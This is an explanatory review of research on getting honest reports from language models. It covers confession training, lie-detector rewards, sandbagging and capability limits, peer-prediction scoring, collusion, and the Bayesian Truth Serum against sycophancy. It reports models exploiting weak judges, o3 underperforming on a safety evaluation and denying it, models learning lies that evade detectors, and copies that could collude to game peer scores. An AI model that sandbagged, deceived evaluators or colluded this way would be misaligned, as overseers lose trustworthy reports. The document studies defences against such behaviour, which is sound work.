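OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for getting a model to report what it has done. After its main answer, the model writes a separate "confession" in which it lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it followed each one and where it was unsure. A second model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting to a shortcut does not lower the model's reward.

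OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends partly on how often it broke them. If it did so in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left more than a fifth of the violations unconfessed. OpenAI reports that almost all the failures to confess came from real confusion, such as not noticing a mistake. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, the model's answers in those cases were honest but not truthful.

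The training used no labels showing whether the model had really followed its instructions. OpenAI argues that it still worked because a true account backed by evidence is generally easier to produce than an invented one that will convince the judge. One experiment supports this claim about inductive bias. The researchers deliberately used a weaker model to judge both the main answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, which scored higher while becoming less accurate. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end they disclosed nearly every violation.

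A robustly capable model would have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes when writing confessions, too. The trained model did not, perhaps because honest confessions already scored well, leaving little to gain. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says it used relatively little computation and data. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the confessions would stay honest with more training, which would give the model more opportunities to find false accounts that the judge accepts.

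### Rewarding what a lie detector accepts

Feedback based on a model's internals might avoid the theorems' assumption about behaviour, but the detector then acts as an evaluator and can make mistakes of its own. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied training with such a detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful reply and one that contradicted information the model had received. They used 5% of the set to train a detector on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The detector caught between about 35% and 99.8% of lies, depending on how many false alarms they accepted.

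The researchers imagined annotators who prefer a lie unless the detector exposes it. A truthful reply was worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 points and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a lie with probability d, the lie is worth 2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d on average, which is less than 1 if the detector catches more than a third of lies. A model that cannot predict which lies will escape detection should therefore become honest with even a mediocre detector, but a model that learns to predict this can earn 2 points by telling only those lies.

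Training with a lie detector produced honest models in some cases and models that usually lied in others. When the training method had the model write new replies and rewarded the best ones, some models lied more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies, or if the researchers imposed a strong enough penalty for moving away from the starting model. When models learned only from a fixed set of replies, they lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. This second method gives a model far fewer chances to find lies that the detector misses.

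These results suggest that developers can influence whether they get an honest model or an evasive one, even though the reward permits both. The results come from small models that already had training in honesty, and Cundy and Gleave note that other starting points might give different results. Training the detector also required correct labels, and every lie contradicted facts in the prompt, which an evaluator could have checked.

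### Capability that a model can hide

A model can also give false information about its abilities by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Cywiński and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it. Bergemann and colleagues start from the premise that a capable model can perform like a weak one, but not the reverse. A high score therefore proves ability, but a low score could come from either kind of model.

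They ask when a developer should let test results determine what a model may do. In their simplest version, the state of the world is a number θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the model sees it. The developer wants the model to choose an action a equal to θ, and loses (a − θ)² if it chooses a different one. The model prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. Its capability c is the highest action it can take. The developer can cap the model's actions, for example with a spending limit.

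If the developer knew the bias b, the best limit would be 1 − b. The limit L matters only when the model would otherwise exceed it, which happens when θ is between L − b and 1. The action is then always L, which does the least damage when L is the midpoint of that range, so that 1 − L = b. A more biased model should therefore have a tighter limit.

Now suppose the bias falls as capability rises, with b = 0.5 − 0.4c. A model with capability 0.5 has a bias of 0.3 and should face a limit of 0.7. A model with capability 1 has a bias of 0.1 and should face a limit of 0.9. Doing badly on the test would only reduce the more capable model's freedom. By asking about capability, the developer does as well here as if she already knew everything about the model.

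If the bias instead rises with capability, with b = 0.4c − 0.1, a model with capability 0.75 should face a limit of 0.8 and one with capability 1 a limit of 0.7. The more capable model then gains by scoring only 0.75 on the test. The developer could tighten the weaker model's limit to 0.75 without affecting that model, which cannot go higher anyway, but a limit of 0.75 is still looser than 0.7. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias rises with capability, no set of limits based on test results does better than a single limit for every model. Testing doesn't help because the models that most need a tight limit can get a looser one by scoring lower. If capabilities are evenly spread between 0.5 and 1, the best single limit in this example is about 0.75.

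The developer has to know which case she is in, and she cannot learn this from test scores alone. The analysis also assumes that capability determines bias exactly, and it covers only upper limits on what a model may do. Rewards that depend on other models' reports can achieve more in theory. Better tests could also make capability harder to hide. Bergemann and colleagues mention adding a little noise to a model's internal activity, although Cywiński and colleagues found that this did little to reveal their models' secrets.

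### Whether a model has beliefs to report

Defining honesty as reporting one's best guess assumes that the model has one. Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, even in people. Some identify beliefs with representations inside the mind, and others with patterns of behaviour. Friedl and colleagues represent a model's beliefs as its picture of what causes what, and try not to take sides on whether the model has a mind.

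*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) uses practical criteria for belief, such as whether a system responds to new information and is reasonably consistent. It tests whether changing one of a model's beliefs also changes those that follow from it and leaves unrelated ones alone. *Are language models rational?* (2024) raises the more basic worry that a model's internal states may represent the world without being beliefs, because a state is a belief only if it counts as defective when false.

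A model that reviews code may represent both whether the code is correct and whether the engineer will think it is. The second representation can accurately predict the engineer's judgment even when that judgment is wrong. A detector meant to read the model's beliefs from its internals could pick out either representation if it is trained only on cases where the engineer is right.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested how deep a model's beliefs go by implanting false ones. It assessed whether the model applied an implanted fact in other contexts, whether it maintained the fact under scrutiny, and whether the fact looked like a genuine belief in the model's internals. Training the model on artificial documents that treated the fact as true did well on all three tests. Stating the fact in the prompt or directly editing the network produced shallower changes, which collapsed under scrutiny or were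 unreliable. Models can apparently hold some isolated facts firmly enough to report them, but they also repeat claims that they would abandon after a few more questions.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models with 7 to 27 billion parameters to accept facts marked with a special tag. The models acted on false facts more often when the facts were presented as a story. If framing affects what a model appears to believe, a single answer is weak evidence of a stable belief, and comparing answers to related questions may be more informative. The researchers made no claim about whether a model believed facts about its own situation, because its behaviour could not show whether it believed them or was going along with what it had been told. They also warned that penalizing any mention of the tag could teach a model to stop mentioning it without changing what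 it believes. Rewarding confessions carries a similar risk because the reward also depends on what the model writes.

Even a model with stable beliefs might have none about what the developer is asking. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developer and the model divide the world into the same variables, and they leave open what an honest answer would be if a question matched none of the model's variables. The model would probably answer anyway, as annotators do when they have no preference.

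## Scoring several models against one another

A developer who cannot check a model's answer can ask other models the same question and compare their answers. At the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Qiu and colleagues presented a way to turn this comparison into a score. They adapted a mechanism that Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu had designed for three people answering a single question. Miller and colleagues' payment rule requires knowing what one answer implies about another, and Qiu and colleagues use a language model to provide this information. Lu, Xu and colleagues had earlier used language models as predictors to score people's written feedback, such as peer reviews.

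In their conference slides, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, because going around the larger circle adds a turn to the obvious answer of 3, the ratio of the radii. The problem appeared in the American SAT in 1982, and its setters got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that most people will say 3, while someone who believes it is 3 has no reason to expect 4. An asker who can't do the mathematics could therefore have two people predict each other's answers and trust the better predictor.

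This works only if both respondents are honest. A respondent who wanted to mislead the asker could accurately predict the other's answer and still give a false answer of her own. Qiu and colleagues therefore ask the participants only for answers and have a third party make the predictions.

### How the score works

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. One acts as the source and another as the target. A further model, the "expert", estimates the probability of the target's answer twice, once after seeing the source's answer and once without it. The source earns

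log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

Each participant takes a turn as the source for every other participant, and its final score is the average of its scores. The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to score.

The expert assigns probabilities to answers and writes nothing itself. Its prompt describes two students, Alice (the source) and Bob (the target), and shows three earlier questions with both students' answers. The prompt then gives the new question and Alice's answer, and the researchers calculate the probability that the expert assigns to the exact wording of Bob's answer. They repeat the calculation with a prompt that leaves Alice out. In one example from Qiu and colleagues, the log-probability of the target's answer was −309.0 without the source's answer and −325.4 with it. The source's answer made the target's harder to predict, so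 the source lost 16.4 points.

The annotation example gives a case small enough to calculate. Suppose the participants are models that judge answers exactly as well as the annotators did, and the expert knows the figures:

| | Target says "sound" | Target says "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's prediction without the source | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Prediction after the source says "sound" | 0.85 | 0.15 |
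| Prediction after the source says "flawed" | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Score for a source that says "sound" | +0.06 | −0.29 |
| Score for a source that says "flawed" | −0.29 | +0.69 |

A model that has found a flaw has an expected score of 0.4 × 0.69 − 0.6 × 0.29 = +0.10 if it reports the flaw and −0.08 if it hides it. A model that has judged the answer sound has an expected score of +0.01 if it says so and −0.14 if it claims a flaw. Honest models average 0.028 points, which is the Shannon mutual information between their judgements.

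Real answers in the experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and included the reasoning, so the score rewards anything in the source's text that helps predict the target's text, whether that is the right conclusion, the same method or the same turn of phrase. The three earlier questions partly correct for this. Both prompts include them, so the expert can already see how Bob usually writes, and a habit that never changes adds little to the score. Similarities that vary with the question still count, even if they have nothing to do with the truth.

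### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that participants and experts share a common prior. Under this assumption, honest answers from participants and honest predictions from experts form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payoff. Experts have a reason to be honest because their predictions earn a logarithmic score. The result for participants follows from the data processing inequality, since distorting an answer cannot increase what it reveals about another answer.

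Other equilibria can still give the models the same scores. If all the models swapped their labels and the expert learned to expect it, their scores would not change. The theorem also assumes that the expert calculates probabilities correctly from the shared prior. A very small language model cannot do this for long answers to hard questions, so the case for weak experts depends on experiments.

The second theorem drops the common prior. It treats each participant's and expert's prior as an independent draw from one population of priors. With a small change to the scoring, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if the pools are large enough. With probability 1 − δ, no participant can gain more than ε by lying if the numbers of experts and of participants are both at least

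(16(I + L) / ε) × log( (I + L) / ε + |A| / δ ).

Here I limits how strongly one answer can be related to another, L limits how far the priors can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers.

In the annotation example, I is log 2, or 0.69, because a "flawed" report at most doubles the chance of another. If the priors never differ by more than a factor of two in the probability they give an answer, L is also 0.69. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula then requires about 880 experts and 880 participants. For free text of up to 1,023 characters, the number of possible answers alone would raise both figures to more than a million. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so much smaller pools may work, but the theorem doesn't explain why one expert and four participants would be enough.

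Qiu and colleagues also propose a large pool to address the problem of the sole expert, because a model in a large and varied group could never be sure that it alone knew something. The slides describe this remedy as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution.

### Repairing a deceptive model

To test the score as a training reward, Qiu and colleagues first made a model dishonest. They assembled 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law, and rewrote them to require free-text answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers.

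To repair the damaged model, the researchers had four copies of the original model answer the questions and told one of them to deceive. The expert was SmolLM, a model with 135 million parameters. For each question, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, then trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer. They used the answer key only to measure the results. The original model's accuracy was 50.80%.

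| Steps of training on deceptive answers | Accuracy after deceptive training | Best accuracy after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.10% | 47.91% | 62% |
| 5,000 | 37.45% | 44.08% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.24% | 43.23% | 54% |

Qiu and colleagues say that the repair training recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the recovery was closer to half after the two longer periods of deceptive training. These figures are the best results reached during the repair, and a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop to get them.

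The usual alternative to peer prediction is to have a language model judge give each answer a mark from 1 to 10. Training on peer prediction scores from the 135-million-parameter expert worked better than training on marks from a judge with 7 billion parameters, about 50 times its size.

The same training had little effect on the original, undamaged model. The training seems to have undone a deception the researchers had introduced, without drawing out knowledge the model was not already using. Three of the four participants were honest, so the damaged model mostly learned to prefer the kind of answer an honest majority gives.

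### Weak experts and strong participants

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether they could use the scores to identify dishonest answers without further training. They instructed some copies of the same model to be honest and others to be deceptive, then measured how well a participant's score predicted whether it had been honest. The participants had 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters, and the experts had from 135 million to 7 billion.

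Judges that scored the answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size. A strong model can write a false answer that convinces a weak judge. Peer prediction became better at detecting deception as the size gap between the participants and the expert grew, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger.

The researchers explain this by comparing the expert to a juror, the target to a defendant and the source to an informant. A juror as capable as the defendant can work out most of the answer alone, so the informant's testimony makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on the testimony, so an honest informant improves the prediction a lot and a lying one spoils it, which widens the gap between the two informants' scores.

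Detecting deception is not the same as detecting mistakes. In another test, the participants were four models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers measured the correlation between the score of each answer and whether it was correct:

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
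| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low even for a good score, but that doesn't explain the negative ones. With the largest expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. The best expert, with half a billion parameters, beat every judge with up to 3 billion, though it beat the 3-billion-parameter judge only slightly. The judge with 7 billion parameters beat every expert.

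The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

How well an expert works depends on more than its size. In tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of Mistral 7B, the honest copy scored higher on 77% of questions when Qwen2.5 7B was the expert, but on only 53% when the expert was Mistral 7B, which is about the same size. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the expert and the 7-billion-parameter version as participants, the honest copy scored higher on only 44% of questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers. A developer who does this still needs an answer key for those questions, and must assume that the expert that does best on them also does best on questions whose answers can't be checked.

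### A panel of models that label answers

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel of models, called discriminators, to label another model's answers as correct or incorrect, instead of scoring free text. The model that writes the answers, called the generator, is instructed either to answer a question correctly or to answer it incorrectly. It earns a reward when the majority label matches the instruction.

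Each discriminator is scored against each of its peers using Kong's determinant score, which needs no separate expert, and its reward is the sum of those scores. The method then shifts the probabilities with which each discriminator gives its labels and the generator gives its answers towards those with higher rewards, without changing the models' weights. In the experiments, it made ten such adjustments for each batch of eight questions.

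Chen and colleagues prove that the discriminators' behaviour converges to a truthful equilibrium, but they assume that it starts close to honesty and stays there. Some such restriction is unavoidable because the determinant score is just as high when a discriminator swaps the labels. They also assume that the discriminators make independent mistakes because each model runs separately. Separate runs prevent the models from copying each other, but the models can still have learned the same mistakes. Two of the three discriminators and the generator were Qwen models.

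The experiments used multiple-choice questions. ARC contains school science questions, MMLU covers many academic and professional subjects, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The baselines in the table are majority votes by the same discriminators under four other ways of ranking answers:

| Question set | Best baseline | Best single discriminator beforehand | Majority vote with the new method |
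|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

On MMLU, the method beats the best baseline by almost 11 percentage points, but on three of the four sets the strongest discriminator alone also beats every baseline. The method's gains over the strongest discriminator range from 1.4 to 8 points. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, because a developer without an answer key would not know which discriminator was strongest. On GPQA, where each question has four options, even the improved figure is below the 25% expected from guessing.

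The weaker discriminators changed the most. On MMLU, the three began with accuracies of 42%, 46% and 63%, and all ended between 68% and 69%. None of them was told to lie or had anything to gain by lying, so the experiment tested whether the score helps models pool what they know, not whether it makes a dishonest model honest.

### Rewards for a model with its own goals

The methods above assume that a model cares only about its score. Bergemann and colleagues ask what a designer can achieve when models also care about what happens, and when the designer wants to control their actions as well as their reports. They found that testing a single model is useless if more capable models are also more biased, but that a designer with two or more models can achieve far more.

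A model's "type" includes its abilities, its preferences and its beliefs about the other models. Every model reports its type, and the designer recommends an action to it. The reward has three parts. The first scores the model's report against the other models' reports, using the quadratic score and the beliefs that go with the reported type. The second cancels whatever the model itself would gain from the action. The third is an unlimited penalty for taking any action the designer did not recommend.

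In their example, the state of the world is 1 or 0 with equal probability. If it is 1, two models both have type H. If it is 0, one has type H and the other type L, and either model is equally likely to be the H. The human wants both models to take the action that matches the state, while each model always prefers action 1. Action 1 is therefore right only if both models have type H.

A model of type H gives a probability of 2/3 to the other being H, and a model of type L is certain of it. If the other model reports honestly, the expected scores are:

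| Model's real type | Reports H | Reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| L | 7/9 | 1 |

Honest reporting scores 2/9 more than misreporting in both cases. As in the earlier peer prediction rules, this gain is the squared distance between the two sets of beliefs. The designer learns both types and can recommend the right action every time.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that the same construction can implement any rule the models are able to carry out, provided that different types of a model have different beliefs about the other models. This condition is stochastic relevance applied to everything private about a model. Types can even have different priors. The score only has to be large enough to outweigh anything else a model could gain by lying. If that gain could be 1 point, the designer in this example would multiply the score by 4.5. If the two types' forecasts differed by only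 one percentage point, the multiplier would have to be 5,000. A company that paid people could not afford this, but a developer can multiply a training reward without spending anything.

The larger difficulty is that the designer must know what each type believes. Qiu and colleagues ask an expert model to estimate how one answer bears on another, but Bergemann and colleagues assume the designer already knows this. A developer would have to know, for example, how a model that hides its abilities and a weaker model differ in their expectations about other models. The general formula also allows the reward to depend on the true state of the world, although the example doesn't need this. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark rather than a practical scheme.

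Besides honesty, their example has an equilibrium in which one model always reports H and the other always reports L. The first earns 1/9 and would get −1 if it switched to L, while the second earns 1 and would get 7/9 if it switched to H, so neither gains by switching. The designer learns nothing from these reports, and the second model earns more than the 2/3 it would average if both were honest.

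### Collusion between models

Models could coordinate more easily than annotators who have never met. Under Qiu and colleagues' theorem, honesty gives participants at least as high a score as any other equilibrium, but the theorem covers only strategies that start from a participant's own private answer. Two copies of a model given the same question can instead derive the same arbitrary answer from the question's wording, without exchanging messages.

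In the annotation example, two copies of a model might call an answer "sound" whenever it had an even number of letters. Once the expert learned that their labels always matched, each copy would earn about 0.69 points per answer, compared with 0.028 for honest judgement. Annotators gained the same advantage by judging length, but the copies could choose from an unlimited number of features.

Sources can gain even more from collusion when the answers are free text. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so in the illustration with a log-probability of −309.0, a source that gave exactly the same text as the target could earn up to 309 points. Repeating one fixed response to every question would earn almost nothing, because the expert would predict it from the earlier examples. Colluding sources gain only if their shared text changes with the question in a way the expert cannot predict.

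Qiu and colleagues do not cover collusion in their theorems, but they report early experiments with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, in which they instructed one, two or three copies to deceive. With Mistral 7B as the expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With the much smaller SmolLM 360M as the expert, the honest copies scored higher even when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

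The researchers also calculated what each participant would have scored if it alone had switched from honesty to deception, or the reverse. With the small expert, honesty scored higher overall, even in groups with a deceptive majority. That is encouraging for training, which compares the rewards for a model's own possible answers. But a developer who used the scores only to rank the models could still have ranked the deceptive ones first.

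Another worry is that the score only measures resemblance to the majority. To test this, Qiu and colleagues used three honest and three deceptive participants from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. Smaller experts were again better at distinguishing the honest participants from the deceptive ones. This result makes that explanation less likely, at least when the deceivers are not in the majority.

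Each of these deceptive models followed its own instruction to give false answers, and none tried to coordinate its answers with the others. The experiments therefore test models that lie separately, which is easier for the method to handle than lies they have agreed on.

A convention could also develop without any model planning it. If a developer repeatedly trained all the participants on their scores, training would reinforce any accidental similarity that made one answer more useful for predicting another. Qiu and colleagues' results provide little evidence about this, because they trained on pairs of answers chosen in advance. Cundy and Gleave's models lied much less when they learned from a fixed set of replies than when they could write new ones and discover what earned a reward. Qiu and colleagues also did not train the expert, and they list collusion and training all three roles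 together as future work.

One suggested defence against collusion is to use a large and diverse group of models, possibly with people included. A developer can choose models from different companies and keep them from communicating. It is unclear how much diversity this provides, because companies train their models on similar data and with similar methods. Models can also share errors without colluding.

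Bergemann and colleagues propose a different defence, pairing models whose incentives conflict. Suppose two models each state a number. One is biased towards a figure 0.3 above the truth and the other towards a figure 0.3 below it. The designer knows that the biases are equal and opposite but not their size. Each model loses the square of the distance between its stated figure and the one it is biased towards, and the designer adds a penalty of 4.5 times the squared difference between the two stated figures. In the only equilibrium, one model states a figure 0.03 above the truth and the other a figure 0.03 below it. A heavier penalty would bring both closer to the truth.

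This penalty is a simple reward for agreement, which did badly in earlier sections. It works here because the models are biased in opposite directions and the truth lies between them. If both models were biased towards a figure 0.3 too high, they would agree on it and incur no penalty. To use this defence, a developer has to know how the models' biases are related, which is hardest to establish for models with similar training.

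### Does prompted deception resemble learned deception?

Most of the deceivers in Qiu and colleagues' experiments were ordinary models prompted to give false but extremely convincing answers. The researchers used another model to remove any admissions that an answer was false. A question usually has far more wrong answers than right ones, so honest answers to it tend to resemble each other, while separate lies need not. This favours a score based on how well one answer predicts another.

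The model in the training experiment learned to deceive from 50,000 model-generated deceptive answers. A better test used a question-answering model that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF, which learned to defend false answers without anyone asking it to. Qiu and colleagues compared it with the Llama 2 model it was trained from, and included participants from other model families. They again found that smaller experts were better at identifying deception. The result suggests that the method does not depend on an explicit instruction to lie.

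However, that model had learned to persuade human evaluators, not to earn a high peer prediction score. A model trained on the score for long enough might learn to tell lies that score better, since its false answers would only need to help the expert predict what the other participants say.

Evaluation simulators would be especially difficult to detect, because models that have learned to imitate the same evaluator will give the same false answers. Suppose most of the participants are simulators and their evaluator overlooks a certain kind of bug. When an honest model reports the bug, the expert expects the others to report it too, but they all say the code is correct. If the honest model's report lowers the expert's probability that another model will say "correct" from 0.9 to 0.1, that report scores log(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.2. The model would have earned a small positive score by calling the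 code correct.

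## Scoring a model's answers against its own other answers

A developer with only one model can still compare its answers. A language model's output is partly random, so the developer can sample many answers to the same question, which may differ each time. The developer can also check whether the model's answers to different questions are consistent. But all these answers come from the same network, so anything it has learned wrongly can affect all of them.

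### Rewarding the majority answer

The simplest approach is to trust the most common answer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes two versions. Self-consistency decoding samples several lines of reasoning and keeps the answer that most of them reach. Test-time reinforcement learning rewards the model for giving the majority answer. Researchers have used both to improve reasoning.

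Majority voting makes a model more likely to give its usual answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time. A majority of 64 samples will be right about 93% of the time. On a question the model gets right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 4% of the time. If a test contains equal numbers of both kinds of question, voting makes the answers much more consistent but hardly changes overall accuracy.

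Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found in *Consensus is not verification* (2026) that polling a model's answers did not consistently improve accuracy and could amplify shared misconceptions. Mytsyk and colleagues cite this paper.

### BTS as a reward against sycophancy

A user's opinion can change the answer a model gives most often, because models often give the answer a user seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by using the Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS) as a training reward. For each question, the model writes a group of 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how common each answer will be. BTS rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than the group predicted. A training method called GRPO then makes responses more likely if they score above the group's average and less likely if they score below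 it.

The annotation example can show how this differs from majority voting. Suppose a model judges AI answers while a user insists that each one is sound. Without the user, 90% of the model's samples would call most of the answers "sound", but only 40% would do so for the remaining fifth. With the user present, a quarter of the samples repeat the user's view whatever their own reasoning concludes. If every sample makes the best prediction it can, the answers score as follows in a large group:

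| | Answers that 90% would call sound | Answers that 40% would call sound |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say "sound" under pressure | 92.5% | 55% |
| BTS score for saying "sound" | +0.07 | −0.34 |
| BTS score for saying "flawed" | −0.50 | +0.80 |

In the right-hand column, the user's pressure has turned "sound" from the minority answer into the majority answer. Rewarding the majority answer would therefore train the model to agree with the user. BTS instead rewards "flawed", because that answer is still more common than the samples predicted. With prediction scores included, samples that follow their own reasoning average about +0.02, and samples that follow the user average about −0.07.

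Mytsyk and colleagues prove that this ordering holds on average across questions in a large enough group, whatever share of the samples is sycophantic. The ordering can fail on individual questions, and they do not prove that training will make the model less sycophantic. Their proof assumes that the samples act like respondents with private signals and a common prior. A common prior is easier to defend for samples of one model than for people, because the samples come from the same network and prompt.

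The researchers trained SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 800 true-or-false questions about subjects such as science, health and common myths, without using the correct answers. Each question came with a statement of the user's opinion. They then asked the model 100 new questions with and without such a statement. Adding the opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of the questions before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by 2 percentage points.

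Mytsyk and colleagues prompted the model to predict the percentage of people who would answer "true", but scored this prediction against the model's own sampled answers. They chose this wording because a language model has no natural group of peers to predict. They did not check how well the two percentages matched.

### Which part of the reward mattered

The researchers also trained the model with parts of the BTS score, with other peer-prediction rules and with correct answers. The table gives changes in percentage points when the prompt asked only for an answer:

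| Reward | Change in answer flips | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full BTS | −19.0 | +13 |
| BTS, answer score counted twice | −14.0 | +12 |
| BTS, prediction score counted twice | −21.0 | +16 |
| Answer score only | +24.5 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | +11 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15.0 | +14 |
| Robust BTS | +11.3 | −13 |
| Robust BTS with a fixed total payment | +0.2 | −5 |
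| Correct answers | −18.0 | +17 |

Robust BTS has the best theoretical guarantee for small groups, but it made the model more sycophantic. The Peer Truth Serum, which gives higher scores for matching on rarer answers and requires no predictions, worked almost as well as BTS. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers reduces sycophancy. However, Robust BTS compares each response with only two others, so its scores are also much noisier, and this noise alone could explain the increase in sycophancy.

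The prediction score is harder to reconcile with their explanation. It doesn't depend on the model's answer, yet training on it alone achieved most of the reduction. The researchers suggest that the prompt itself may have helped, since it described a reward for answers that were more common than expected. Samples that give the majority answer may also make better predictions, so that rewarding good predictions indirectly reinforces that answer. The researchers didn't test either idea.

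Each configuration had only one training run, and each test question is worth one percentage point, so small differences in the table are weak evidence. The large differences are stronger evidence, especially the failure of the answer score when used alone.

### When all the answers become the same

The model trained on the answer score alone learned to give the same answer to every question. Its validation accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected on a balanced set of true-or-false questions. When the prompt also asked for a percentage, the model's answer flipped much less often than before training, because it gave the same answer either way.

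This can happen because predictions may lag behind answers. Suppose 63 of 64 sampled answers are "true", and each comes with a prediction that 80% will be "true". "True" then scores +0.21, because it is more common than predicted, and the single "false" scores −2.55. Training pushes the model even further towards "true". The prediction score is meant to prevent this by correcting the 80% prediction.

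Once all 64 samples say "true" and predict 100%, every response scores zero. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, so the model gets no signal to keep or change this answer. A majority reward would also give no signal here, because all the samples would earn the same reward. Before that point, a majority reward always pushes towards agreement, while BTS does so only when the samples underestimate how common the majority answer is.

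The full BTS reward didn't prevent collapse either. Mytsyk and colleagues applied it to four more models. One of them, Phi-3, also ended up giving identical answers with and without the user's opinion, and their rule for choosing the best version selected that version because its answers never flipped. They replaced it with an earlier version after looking at its accuracy, so this was the only BTS run for which they needed an answer key.

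The researchers also tested the five models in conversations in which a user pushes back for five turns, and counted how many turns each model held its position before first giving way:

| Model | Change in answer flips, in points | Change in turns before giving way |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | −19.0 | +0.79 |
| Phi-3-mini (earlier version for flips) | −9.2 | +1.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.7 | +0.28 |
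| Qwen3-4B | +2.0 | +0.18 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +3.0 | +0.62 |

On the true-or-false questions, only SmolLM3 clearly improved under both prompts. Some of the other models had less room to improve. Qwen3, for example, initially flipped on only 10% of questions. The results for conversations look more consistent, but in two of the three kinds of conversation a model could score well by never varying its answer.

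BTS also takes a lot of computation, mostly to generate 64 responses per question. Fine-tuning on labelled questions with made-up user opinions cut SmolLM3's flips to 1% with about one eightieth of the computation. Rewarding correct answers with the same procedure as BTS took nearly three quarters as much computation as BTS. For true-or-false questions, where labels are easy to get, a developer has little reason to choose BTS. The method would be most useful where nobody can supply the labels, but Mytsyk and colleagues warn that if the model's own belief is wrong, the reward will preserve the error.

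### Labels that predict each other

Comparing a model's answers to different questions avoids the need to sample many answers to each one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of this kind called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training from human feedback. It searches for a set of labels that fit together according to this model, then trains the model on them.

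For a set of examples x with labels y, ICM tries to maximize

U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other examples and their labels) − (number of contradictions),

where α is a weight, usually between 20 and 50. To calculate the sum, the researchers show the model all the other labelled examples and ask how probable it finds the remaining label. Wen and colleagues call this mutual predictability. It resembles peer prediction, except that each label's "peers" are labels for other questions.

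Mutual predictability alone could reward calling everything "true", since the model could then easily predict the next label. The penalty for contradictions helps prevent this. For example, two solutions to a maths problem cannot both be right if their final answers differ, and two answers cannot each be better than the other.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one gradually:

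1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, or returns to one that already has a label, and assigns the label the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the best.
4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls, it may still accept the change, but this becomes less likely for larger falls and later in the search.

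Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. When Wen and colleagues started the search with every label wrong, final accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

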